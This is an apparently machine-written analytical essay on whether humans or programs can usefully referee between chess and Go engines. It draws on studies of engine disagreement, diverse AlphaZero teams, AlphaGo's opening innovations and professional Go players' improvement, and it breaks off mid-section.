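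Leela was probably closer than it looked. It had already spent 7.4% of its 60 million positions, about 4.4 million, on the check. At that rate, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million positions in total, although a search that starts one move later doesn't behave in exactly the same way. A person who suspected the right move could have helped by playing it on the analysis board, as in Günes's 2014 game.

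The study is from 2021, before Leela's developers adopted transformers, so it does not show that today's Leela would fail. Neither does *Impartial Games* (2022), which gives other positions where an older Leela network had trouble finding a winning move. The paper attributes the trouble to parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found a more basic weakness. It tested Leela on pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped, and Leela gave some pairs opposite evaluations. But Leela examined only about 400 positions for each evaluation, a tiny fraction of what it would examine in a tournament game. A longer search would correct many of these errors.

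Leela does not always calculate worse than Stockfish. In game 9 of the 2020 superfinal, the imposed opening made White sacrifice a knight, and Leela, playing White, later gave up a bishop as well. At one point Stockfish evaluated the position at -1.55, a serious disadvantage for White, while Leela evaluated it at -0.11, close to equal. On move 16 Stockfish switched to a different defence, and its evaluation moved close to Leela's. In its original line, Stockfish had apparently missed a quiet knight move that gave White enough compensation for the lost material. The game ended in a draw.

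### Have the two types converged?

Their evaluations have come closer together. The Season 27 summary singled out game 94, where Stockfish's evaluation showed a win and Leela's was close to zero, because such large differences had become "quite rare" in recent superfinals. This is one close follower's impression, not a count, but it is what one would expect after Stockfish adopted a neural network and began training on Leela's data.

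The engines' evaluations still differ widely at times. In the last game of Season 28, Leela, playing Black, gave up a pawn to open lines against Stockfish's king. Stockfish's evaluation rose while Leela's showed no danger, and by the time Leela's changed, it was too late to save the attack. Stockfish survived and won the endgame. Stockfish was also right in game 91, the blocked position in which Leela's evaluation stayed too high. In game 9 of 2020, Leela was right instead. These games show that either engine can be wrong, but they are too few to show how often.

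The engines' moves differ more than their evaluations do. Because the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, both must choose a move in the same position as soon as the imposed moves end. In the 2024 superfinal, they chose different moves immediately in 12% of the game pairs, and in 54% they shared at most one move before diverging. The longest shared sequence was 25 plies. But most openings offer several moves of similar strength, so many of these disagreements probably had no effect on the result.

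The Season 28 pairs give a rough idea of which engine is right when their differences matter. Of the 24 pairs in which one engine got more from the opening than the other, Stockfish did better in 19 and Leela in five. Always following Stockfish would therefore have meant backing the less successful engine in about one in five of these pairs.

That proportion doesn't measure how often Leela had the better move. Each game involved dozens of decisions, and a small mistake late on could outweigh several better choices before it. The weaker engine would also win a few pairs by luck, even if it had exactly the same blind spots as the stronger one. To measure real differences, someone would have to collect the positions where the engines choose different moves, play each move out many times with both engines, and count how often Leela's choice scores better.

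## What a referee needs to know, and whether a program can do the job

How good a referee has to be depends on how often the engines disagree and how often the stronger one is right. Suppose two engines propose different moves in a share d of positions, and that one of the two moves is always better. The stronger engine has the better move in a share p of these disagreements, and the referee picks the better move in a share q. Compared with always following the stronger engine, the referee's gain is

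gain = d(q - p)

Suppose the engines disagree on one move in ten (d = 0.1) and the stronger one is right in 60% of those cases (p = 0.6). A referee who is right in 55% of them does better than a coin toss but still weakens the team, because the gain is 0.1 × (0.55 - 0.6) = -0.005, or one extra mistake in every 200 moves. A referee who is right in 70% of them gains 0.01, or one better move in every 100.

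Even a perfect referee can gain only d(1 - p), which is 0.04 in this example. The possible gain used to be much larger. In the game Althöfer published in 1985, his two computers disagreed on 21 of White's 33 moves, so d was 0.64. The programs had about the same rating, so p was probably close to 0.5, and anyone who chose better than a coin toss would have helped. In the 2024 superfinal, Stockfish and Leela chose different moves at the end of the imposed opening in only 12% of game pairs. Nobody has measured p for this pair, but if it is 0.6, a perfect referee would improve fewer than 5% of moves.

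A referee can't choose a good move that neither engine proposes. To get around this, Althöfer later had each program list several moves and chose from both lists. Althöfer (1998) reports that he beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5-3 this way in shuffle chess, where the pieces start in a random order. Longer lists contain more good moves but also more bad ones, so they help only a referee who can tell them apart.

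### Some choices matter much more than others

The formula assumes that every wrong choice does equal harm. In a real game, most choices barely affect the result, while a few decide it.

In a set of 100 disagreements, 96 might be worth 0.01 of a point each and four worth 0.25 each. If the stronger engine is right on 60 of them, including two of the four big ones, it gains 0.58 + 0.50 = 1.08 points. A referee who is right on only 55, but gets all four big ones, gains 0.51 + 1.00 = 1.51. Under the formula, this referee would still be a liability because q is lower than p.

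In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, a study of cheating, Keren (2026) measured how unequal the stakes can be. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a helper set to 3190 could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Each score below is an average over a million games.

| Help given to White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
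| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

A single strong move raised White's strength by about 140 Elo points when it came at the right moment, but didn't help when the moment was random. The program estimated how much White would gain from help now and how much from waiting, and stepped in only when waiting looked no better. With a simpler rule, under which the program stepped in as soon as the helper's move would raise White's expected score by about 0.2, White scored 0.656.

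Players rated 1500 blunder often, and Keren's helper was vastly stronger, so a referee choosing between two top engines shouldn't expect gains this large. But with top engines the stakes probably vary even more from move to move, because most of their choices leave a drawn position drawn. A referee may therefore do best by following the stronger engine nearly all the time and stepping in only at rare critical moments, though recognising those moments is the hard part.

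### A simulated team with different referees

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) compared several kinds of referee using the same pair of advisers. One adviser was Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves, in a version that imitates players rated about 1900. The other was a Leela network of similar strength, trained only on games against itself. Neither used search. When the advisers agreed, the team played their move, and when they differed, the referee, or "manager", picked one of the two. The team's opponent was Stockfish 11, which looked only one ply ahead.

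Each team played 1,000 games, one with each colour from 500 opening positions. The Elo gains in the table are calculated from the scores.

| Who made the moves | Score | Approximate Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | -35 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Team with an expert manager, searching one ply | 0.4775 | 55 |
| Team with an expert manager, best result at greater depth | 0.501 | 70 |
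| Team with a learned manager | 0.5435 | 100 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.799 | 310 |

The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which evaluated both proposals and picked the one it rated higher. Even at a depth of one ply, it made the team clearly better than either adviser. A manager that chose at random scored between the two advisers, so the gain came from choosing well, and switching between two players with different styles did no obvious harm.

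The learned manager was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein had the team play games and recorded every position where Maia and Leela disagreed. From each of these positions they played the game out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager making the later choices. The network learned from the results which adviser to follow in each position. They then repeated the process with the improved manager. The network's input was the position alone, without the two proposed moves.

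It still did better than the expert, but its lead over the expert's best score is only about twice the standard error, so the true difference could be much smaller. Unlike the expert, it had also trained against the opponent it faced in the test, and may have picked up that opponent's weaknesses as well as the strengths of its own advisers.

### Why more chess skill hardly helped

The expert's results are surprising because it was much stronger than the team. At a depth of 15 plies, it would have scored 0.942 against this opponent if it had chosen its own moves. But as a manager, it did not get the team above 0.501 at any depth.

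Shoresh and Loewenstein think the likely reason is the "curse of knowledge", experts' difficulty in imagining what it is like to know less. The expert evaluates each move as if a player of its own strength will play the rest of the game, but the next moves will come from Maia or Leela. Suppose Leela proposes a sacrifice that wins only if White then finds five exact moves, while Maia proposes a quiet move that keeps a small advantage. An expert that searches deeply finds the win and chooses the sacrifice. But Maia and Leela don't search at all, so they will probably miss one of the five moves, and the team will end up a piece down. A shallower expert would have chosen the quiet move and done better.

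This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The expert might also have scored poorly because both advisers often proposed bad moves. The oracle's score of 0.799 with the same two advisers doesn't rule this out, because the oracle used information no real referee could have. It played each proposal out to the end of the game against the actual opponent, with the better adviser making the team's later moves, and then went back and picked the move that had led to the better result. Its choices could therefore exploit mistakes the opponent hadn't made yet, so the true limit for a real referee is probably well below 0.799.

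The curse of knowledge should matter less for a referee between full-strength engines, because Stockfish and Leela can usually carry out the ideas they propose. It could still cause trouble if the referee switches engines partway through a long plan that the second engine doesn't rate highly.

### What the learned manager had learned

Shoresh and Loewenstein also examined how the learned manager made its choices. It gave more weight to occupied squares than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had programmed in how the pieces move. It gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves. Apparently it had learned some chess, but was choosing the adviser that suited the position rather than comparing the two moves.

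Ideally, a person could learn the same thing as a simple rule. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for one based on familiar features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and the number of legal moves. The manager favoured Maia somewhat more often late in the game and when the opponent had less material left, but every such difference was small. A manager that could only add up weighted features chose the same adviser every time and gained nothing. A large network that could combine the features in more complicated ways scored 0.47, well above Maia alone but below the original manager.

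So a referee for these two advisers couldn't rely on a rule of thumb such as "follow Maia in endgames". Althöfer used such a rule in 1985, always picking the sharper move, and his team lost most of its games.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human referee who knew nothing about chess would probably fail, while Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found that a player's chess rating made almost no difference in centaur games. Both findings can be right if the value of chess knowledge levels off quickly. A referee would then need enough of it to recognise what kind of position is on the board, but beyond that, knowing the advisers would matter more.

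### Unequal advisers

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the team less equal. They kept Maia the same but replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, each time strengthening the opponent so that Leela alone would still score about 50%. With the first of these networks, the expert and the learned manager both still improved on Leela, and the expert now did better than the learned manager. With the next two, neither improved on Leela.

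The formula explains most of this. As Leela improved, it was right in more of the disagreements, so p rose and a manager needed a higher q to break even. The learned manager also had fewer useful examples to learn from, because Maia's move was so rarely better.

The oracle still gained a lot in the most unequal team, though it rarely chose the weaker adviser. Its choices always rested on the assumption that the stronger adviser would play the rest of the game, which may have biased them towards that adviser. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker adviser's contribution consists of "a small kernel of high-impact decisions". This inference agrees with Keren's results and is discouraging for human referees. When the weaker adviser is right only once or twice a game, a referee has to find those moments among dozens of others where following that adviser would be a mistake.

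Today's leading engines may be close enough in strength for a referee to help. In the 2026 qualifying division, according to Chessdom, Stockfish scored 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. The standings imply that each played 56 games. That puts Stockfish about 50 Elo points ahead of Leela, not much more than the gap of about 35 between Maia and Leela in the equal team. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using a new transformer network, beat Stockfish in the final of a TCEC cup and won two other TCEC tournaments. But Reckless has the same basic design as Stockfish and may share many of its mistakes.

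The simulation doesn't show how well a person would referee. Maia imitates people, but it only proposed moves, and programs did all the refereeing. Both advisers were weak because they didn't search, so they made many errors for a referee to catch. The general pattern probably carries over to stronger engines, in that knowledge of the advisers matters a lot and any gain shrinks as the advisers become less equal.

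### A team of AlphaZeros

Althöfer had always hoped that a program would take over the referee's job, but in 1985 he didn't know what criteria it should use. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a program. They suspected that a single AlphaZero has blind spots because it learns only from the kinds of positions that arise in its own games. Ten players with different styles would encounter different positions and might have different blind spots.

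The ten players share one neural network, which receives a label telling it which player it is. Player 0 learns only from winning and losing, as AlphaZero does. The other nine also earn a bonus for playing differently from one another. For each player, the program keeps an average map of where the pieces stand during its games. It then finds the teammate with the most similar map and multiplies the bonus by

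1 - (D/L)³

where D is the distance between the two maps and L is a target distance. If the players are too similar (D is less than L), the factor is positive and the player earns more by moving away from its teammate's style. The factor falls to zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it, which discourages players from being different at the expense of good chess. The whole team trained on the same number of games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

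The players did develop different habits. One, for example, often advanced its g-pawn and placed a bishop behind it. But even engines trained to be different don't disagree very much once they are strong. In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of only 1.65 different moves per position when they searched at length.

Zahavy and colleagues tested each player on the team against an ordinary AlphaZero from 74 lopsided openings selected by Matthew Sadler, at about a tenth of a second per move. Each player played every opening 500 times with each colour. Player 0 scored 54.25%, a lead of about 30 Elo. Picking a suitable player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or about 50 Elo. With perfect hindsight about which player to pick, the team's lead would have been 60 Elo.

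Choosing therefore added about 20 Elo to the best single player, two-thirds of the possible gain. But the program picked one player before the game started, based on how all ten had done in hundreds of earlier games from the same opening. That player then made every move, so the program wasn't refereeing during the game. Its role was closer to that of a team captain deciding who plays which opponent, which is the kind of preparation freestyle players did. This method also can't help in an opening the team has never played.

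### Choosing on puzzles

On puzzles, the program did act as a referee. All ten players searched the position, and a fixed rule then picked one of them. Zahavy and colleagues got better results by picking the least optimistic of the players whose evaluations were close to the highest than by simply picking the player with the highest evaluation, which tends to be too optimistic.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with 100 million positions searched per player and about 20 minutes for Stockfish.

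| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player picked by the rule | At least one of the ten right | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic test positions (1,088) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hard puzzles from Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Positions collected by computer-chess fans (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Fortresses and Penrose-type positions (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
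| Challenge puzzles (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |

The rule helped most with the fans' collection, where it raised the share of positions solved by 9 percentage points over player 0 alone. A perfect referee would have raised it by nearly 16. The rule added nothing on fortresses and Penrose-type positions, where the task is to say whether the position is won, drawn or lost. The rule chose using only the players' own evaluations, which are unreliable in these positions.

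The team's improvement on Penrose-type positions is smaller than press coverage suggests. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With 'Artificial Brainstorming'* says that AlphaZero alone solved less than 4% of them and that the diverse team solved more than half. But the 4% comes from a version of AlphaZero with less training and a search a hundredth as long. With the same training and search as the team, AlphaZero solved 45%, so diversity added between 4 and 9 percentage points.

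The puzzle results also required ten searches instead of one. To check whether the extra computing explained the gain, Zahavy and colleagues let player 0 make several separate attempts at the Lichess puzzles. A team of different players still solved more. They also tried methods that needed less computing, such as picking a player before any search or switching players during one. These did no better than player 0 alone, and some did worse. The program apparently needed each player's finished analysis to choose well.

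### Do programs now run centaur chess?

The economist Tyler Cowen used this work to argue that programs had taken over the human's job. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), he recalls that the human in a centaur team mostly decided which program to follow when the programs gave conflicting advice. He writes that this stopped making sense as engines improved. The choice became worthwhile again when AlphaZero arrived, because it worked so differently from Stockfish, but by then a program was making it.

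Cowen is probably right about the direction, but he claimed more than the evidence showed. Zahavy and colleagues chose between ten closely related players whose evaluations used the same scale. Choosing between Stockfish and Leela is harder because their evaluations aren't directly comparable. The diverse team also solved fewer puzzles than Stockfish 15 in every set, so it hardly showed that having a program choose between engines was now the best way to play chess. Nobody compared the program with a human referee.

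In a more direct test two years later, Ngo and Do (2026), in *Hexaïssa*, trained a network to choose at every move between Stockfish, Leela and a third engine, Obsidian, and to decide how deeply the chosen engine should search. In matches against the three engines individually, the network won 58.5% of its games, drew 29% and lost 12.5%, a score of 73%.

That would be a lead of more than 170 Elo, far more than anyone else has gained by choosing between strong engines, but most of it may come from better use of time. Ngo and Do also tested a version that picked engines at random, and it scored 58%. Random choice among three engines should score about 50% against the same three engines if everyone has equal resources. But the opponents had to stop searching at a fixed limit, such as a depth of 35 plies for Stockfish, even when they had plenty of time left. Hexaïssa could save time on easy positions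 and use it on hard ones, as Stockfish does when it manages its own clock.

The learned chooser seems to have done 15 percentage points better than a random one, but we don't know whether it would beat Stockfish playing normally on the same computer. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) applies a similar idea to a chess language model built from parts that imitate individual grandmasters, but that is weak evidence about the strongest engines.

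### When a simple rule is enough

Sometimes the choice requires hardly any knowledge. In *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024) trained separate neural networks for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame. A fixed rule selects the network for each position using features such as the number of pieces left. In matches of 1,000 games, the combined system beat a single network used for the whole game by about 120 Elo on average, though it remained weaker than Stockfish.

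Any club player could apply this rule. It works because the researchers built the three networks to be good at different things and knew in advance what those things were. The strengths of Maia and Leela did not divide so neatly, and neither do those of Stockfish and Leela. Part of the gain probably comes from having three networks' worth of stored knowledge instead of one, with no loss of speed because only one runs at a time.

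A newer engine can provide the same 100 Elo or so without any choosing between engines. *Chessformer* compared two networks of almost the same size inside Leela, and the newer design was more than 100 Elo stronger. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over the previous version. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 20 Elo that Zahavy and colleagues gained by choosing. Still, someone who spent a year learning when to prefer one engine to another might well gain less than someone who just installed the next release.

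### What is left for a person

If a program can learn to choose between engines, a person will struggle to compete with it on ordinary moves. The program can train on millions of positions and get feedback on every choice, while a human referee rarely finds out whether the rejected move would have been better. Developers can also retrain the program whenever a new engine appears. Zahavy and colleagues needed about a week to train their full team of ten players, whereas Ljubičić spent years getting to know Rybka.

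Correspondence chess gives people more time, but they would be wise to spend it on more computing. When two engines disagree, a player can have each of them play out both moves many times and compare the results. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained their manager in essentially this way, and a short script could do the same for a single position without a person. The result would still depend on how well the engines play those games. If both misjudge a fortress, they may repeat the mistake in every game until the fifty-move rule applies.

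A person's best remaining chance is therefore in positions unlike anything the engines or the chooser have practised on. Zahavy and colleagues tested how well AlphaZero handles such positions. When they let it start training games from the puzzle positions themselves, it solved 96% of the fortress and Penrose-type set. When they held back 17 positions but trained it on close variations of them, it solved 15 of the 17. But when they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only two of 17. It had learned those particular patterns without learning the general idea of a position that nobody can break down.

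A person who does have that idea could recognise a new fortress at once, but as a referee choosing among the ten players' evaluations, they would have improved little on the rule. The rule picked a correct evaluation in about 26 of the 53 positions on average, and at least one player was right in 29. All ten players were wrong in the other 24, so the person could have helped there only by overruling them.

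## Why human judgement of Go positions became unreliable

A person can recognise a chess fortress because the reasons for the draw, such as locked pawns, are visible. Go players have fewer visible signs to rely on. All stones are alike, so players can't see at a glance who is ahead in material, as chess players can. A player loses points when stones are captured, but good players often give up ten stones to gain more elsewhere.

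The score depends mostly on territory, which is uncertain for most of the game. An area belongs to Black only if White can't push back its border or build a group inside it that survives. Many borders stay open until late, so estimating the score at move 50 means predicting how the play along each one will end.

Calculation helps less in Go than in chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so two turns each allow nearly 4 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Players therefore examine only a few moves, chosen using experience and inherited principles. If one of those principles is wrong, they may never look at the best move. Small errors matter too, because a point or two often decides a game between strong players, even though the board has 361 points.

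### Why a leading engine gives points away

The move with the highest estimated score in an engine's analysis may not have the highest winning probability. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve around the expected lead m, with standard deviation s. The chance of winning is then Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In this invented example, a player chooses between an ambitious move and a quiet one, first when ahead and then when behind.

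| Situation | Move | Expected lead in points | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Ambitious | +10 | 8 | 89% |
| Ahead | Quiet | +6 | 3 | 98% |
| Behind | Ambitious | -10 | 8 | 11% |
| Behind | Quiet | -6 | 3 | 2% |

An engine that maximises its chance of winning plays the quiet move when it is ahead, even though this gives up four points on average. The move looks slack to a spectator counting territory. When the same engine is behind, it plays the ambitious move, which looks reckless because it usually makes the defeat larger. A referee who received the quiet move from one engine and the ambitious move from another might think one had evaluated the position incorrectly, when one was maximising points and the other its chance of winning.

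For the same reason, the final margin is a poor measure of how close a game was. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. But the Go programmer Anders Kierulf, quoted by the American Go Association, thought Ke never had a real chance. The commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, judged that AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. So an expert could still tell who was winning, which is much easier than telling which of two good moves is worth half a point more.

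### Move 37 and the sixty online games

Commentators struggled to judge move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players often press down like this on a third-line stone, but pressing on a fourth-line stone was unusual because it lets the opponent take more territory along the side.

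Redmond, who was commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move 37 strange and couldn't say whether it was good. His co-commentator at first thought it was a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and people now usually cite the move as brilliant.

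The win alone doesn't prove that the move was best, since a program that strong might also have won after an ordinary one. But it exposed a problem with expert commentary, because if professionals can't immediately tell an excellent move from a blunder, their surprise is poor evidence against an engine's choice.

Around the start of 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played leading professionals online under the names Magister and Master, and won all 60 games. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so the gap in strength was probably more than 500 Elo points. The games were fast, which favoured the program. Even so, Google DeepMind (2017) reported that the games had influenced many leading professionals, including Ke Jie.

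Ke went on to lose all three of his games against AlphaGo that May. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that, after thousands of years of human effort, "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". The same article notes that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, then won by 89 games to 11 against the version that had defeated Ke. That is a lead of about 360 Elo. The program that had discredited so much human theory was therefore far from perfect play, and its evaluation of any particular opening could also be wrong.

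### The early 3-3 invasion

One of the opening principles AlphaGo overturned concerned the corners, where territory is easiest to surround because the edges of the board already enclose two sides. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. This stone helps its owner towards the centre but leaves space for the opponent to invade underneath it at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner.

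Suppose White has a stone on a corner's 4-4 point and Black invades the corner. White blocks on one side, Black extends along the edge, and after a few more moves Black owns the corner while White has a wall facing the rest of the board. The wall surrounds no territory yet, but it gives White what Go players call influence, which will help in later fights and make it easier to build territory nearby.

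Players used to think Black shouldn't invade the corner in the opening, because a small corner wasn't worth giving White such a strong wall on an almost empty board. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* explains that AlphaGo left out the exchanges at the end of the textbook sequence, which make the corner completely safe but also strengthen White's wall. Without them, Black's corner was slightly less secure, but Black could still complete the sequence later or escape along the side, and White's wall was weaker.

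In an invented example, the textbook sequence gives Black a corner worth 10 points and White a wall worth 14, so Black loses 4 points. If omitting the exchanges reduces the corner to 9 and the wall to 8½, Black gains half a point. A difference of only a few stones reverses the verdict. The result also depends heavily on the value of the wall, which nobody can count. DeepMind acknowledges that influence can't be measured exactly, and credits AlphaGo's judgement to a network that evaluates all the stones on the board together.

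Professionals had probably overvalued powerful-looking walls. In a complicated corner opening called the Magic Sword, AlphaGo let its opponent build one and took territory in return. The wall could even become a target for attack if the opponent didn't reinforce it.

But people who replaced the old rule with "take territory and ignore influence" would still not know when to make an exception. In another game DeepMind describes, AlphaGo had little secure territory while its opponent held three corners, yet AlphaGo's influence extended across the whole board. Elsewhere it crawled along the second line for six stones and gained only four points of territory, which leads to defeat according to a traditional proverb. AlphaGo rated this as worthwhile because the crawl kept White's stones separated, and AlphaGo gradually reduced White's influence afterwards.

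### Two stones and extra time

Even games are a poor measure of the gap between people and today's engines, because the people lose. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the rating formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. That figure is rough, because researchers could only establish AlphaGo Zero's rating through games between programs.

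Handicap games are more informative. In a two-stone game, Black starts with two stones on the board, White moves next, and White gives up nearly all of the usual compensation for moving second. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls this only a slight advantage, roughly one extra move, but among professionals an extra move at the start is worth a lot. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* puts the whole handicap at about 18 points, and a commenter on a Go course about the match reports an engine estimate of 19.

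In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with this handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo played each move within 20 seconds. The organisers chose the handicap and the extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance of winning (Efimenko, 2026, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*).

Shin lost the first game. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he won the second by 4½ points after 290 moves and nearly five hours. This made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He won the third by 11½ points in 221 moves.

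These games allow a rough estimate of how much a top professional loses per move. If an 18-point start made the match about even, Shin must have been losing about 18 points per game to KataGo. He played about 110 moves in the shortest game and 145 in the longest, so he lost an average of only 0.12 to 0.16 points per move. Many of his moves presumably lost nothing and a few lost several points, but even an average loss this small can add up to an enormous difference in strength. The handicap measures playing strength as a whole, including calculation, so only part of this loss comes from bad evaluation.

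Live in the Future subtracts Shin's winning margins from the handicap to estimate that KataGo's advantage fell from at least 18 points in the first game to 13½ in the second and about 7 in the third. It infers that this advantage depends on how the human plays. Three games are too few to establish this, and a player who is comfortably ahead may give up points for safety. But Shin did change his approach after the first game, and he said after the match that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy defeats.

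His explanation resembles the curse of knowledge that Shoresh and Loewenstein suspected in their simulated chess teams. KataGo can handle the fighting that its moves lead to, but a person who copies those moves may not be able to.

### Better judgement or better memory?

The largest study of professional Go players' moves shows that they have improved since engines became available. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go engine to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the engine's own choice, and treated a smaller loss relative to the engine's choice as a better decision. If the engine's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gave 47%, for example, the professional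 had lost 5 percentage points.

According to Scientific American, the quality of human moves stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also started to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, new moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones, so tradition was a reasonable guide, but afterwards new moves became associated with better decisions.

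Engine scores are an imperfect measure of whether people are improving, because anyone who copies engines will score well. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), tested whether a similar measure was related to winning. It compared nearly a million early and middlegame moves by the winners and losers of games between people. The average gap between the player's move and the engine's was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. So the measure reflects playing strength, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and a single move is a weak predictor of who will win.

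The timing alone doesn't prove that engines caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from South Korea, where Go players serving in the army had no access to the new engines. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that these players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. It also describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found a gain of more than half a percentage point in the first year after a free neural engine appeared. The gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

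Players might have learned to judge positions better, or they might have memorised the engines' openings. Minkyu Shin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing moves 1 to 20 with moves 21 to 60. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could not have memorised the best reply to the whole position. Memorised openings therefore could not fully explain any improvement in moves 21 to 60. The researchers concluded that players were making better decisions themselves.

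Their test rules out memory of entire games but not memory of parts of the board. A player who has learned the new version of the 3-3 invasion can use it in a corner on move 30, even if the other three corners match nothing in any database. Choi and colleagues found a quick levelling-off, which one would also expect if players first learned a limited number of new patterns, although slower improvement in judgement might be harder to detect.

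In a repost of a magazine feature, Fanatical Futurist (2026) describes players training to reproduce the engines' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. In *Article*, towforce (2026) quotes Michelle Kim's feature for MIT Technology Review, in which a leading professional says that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses KataGo's recommended move about 37.5% of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5%. Even the most engine-like professional therefore plays a different move most of the time, although many of these alternatives may be just as good. Live in the Future also reports that the first 50 moves of professional games often match AI suggestions. If so, agreement must drop sharply later in the game, when memory is less useful.

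Experts can sometimes learn an engine's ideas as well as its moves. In chess, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that did not appear in human play and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters did better on new positions that used the same concepts. Four people are a small sample, but the method could help with Go because it tests understanding on positions the players haven't memorised.

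The Go studies measured the moves people chose, not their estimates of who was ahead or by how much. A professional may play much better than in 2015 and still be unable to tell which of two engine moves is worth half a point more. To test this, researchers could show professionals pairs of moves from unfamiliar positions, without an engine, and ask which is better and by how many points. They could then compare the answers with results from several engines playing out each position many times. This would show how accuracy depends on the size of the difference between the moves, which matters for a referee.

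### People and engines on the same side

There is far less evidence about human-engine teams in Go than in chess. The best-known event took place in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, on the day between Ke Jie's second and third games against AlphaGo. The professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao played Pair Go against each other, each with AlphaGo as a partner. Partners alternate moves in Pair Go, so each professional made half of their side's moves and could not ask AlphaGo which move to play. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that Lian's team won when Gu's resigned.

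Both teams had the same engine, so the result could show only which pair did better, as in Kasparov's first advanced chess match with Topalov. It couldn't show synergy, because neither pair played against AlphaGo on its own. The format also made synergy unlikely. The human had to play every second move for the team, even though AlphaGo was the stronger player, and AlphaGo had to continue from whatever position its partner left.

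Remarks collected by Google (2017) suggest the professionals mostly learned from their AlphaGo partners. Gu said he expected to learn a lot from AlphaGo's surprising moves. One commentator, Wang Lei, thought both men must have been surprised because every move was so innovative. Another, Kim Sung Yong, compared the players to doctors who accepted AlphaGo's "prescriptions" for problems they hadn't foreseen. These comments come from a promotional event, but they describe players following the engine rather than correcting it.

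In the second game that day, five Chinese world champions discussed their moves and played as a team against a single AlphaGo, losing after 254 moves. Discussion can catch one player's oversight, but it helps less when all five have learned the same mistaken principles. One game isn't enough to measure that effect, and the champions also had to coordinate under pressure.

Go has no well-known counterpart to the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments or ICCF's world championship, where hundreds of games between human-engine teams provide at least indirect evidence of whether humans add value. Shin Jin-seo trained with KataGo for his 2026 match but had no engine during play, so that match doesn't provide such evidence either. A useful first experiment would be to let a professional choose between two engines' moves throughout a match against the stronger engine alone. Go games don't normally end in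 draws, so even a modest improvement would show up in the results sooner than in chess.

### Choosing between moves half a point apart

A simple model shows why such a professional would struggle. Suppose one move is better than another by d points, and the professional's estimate of the difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The professional then has a Φ(d/5) chance of choosing the better move.

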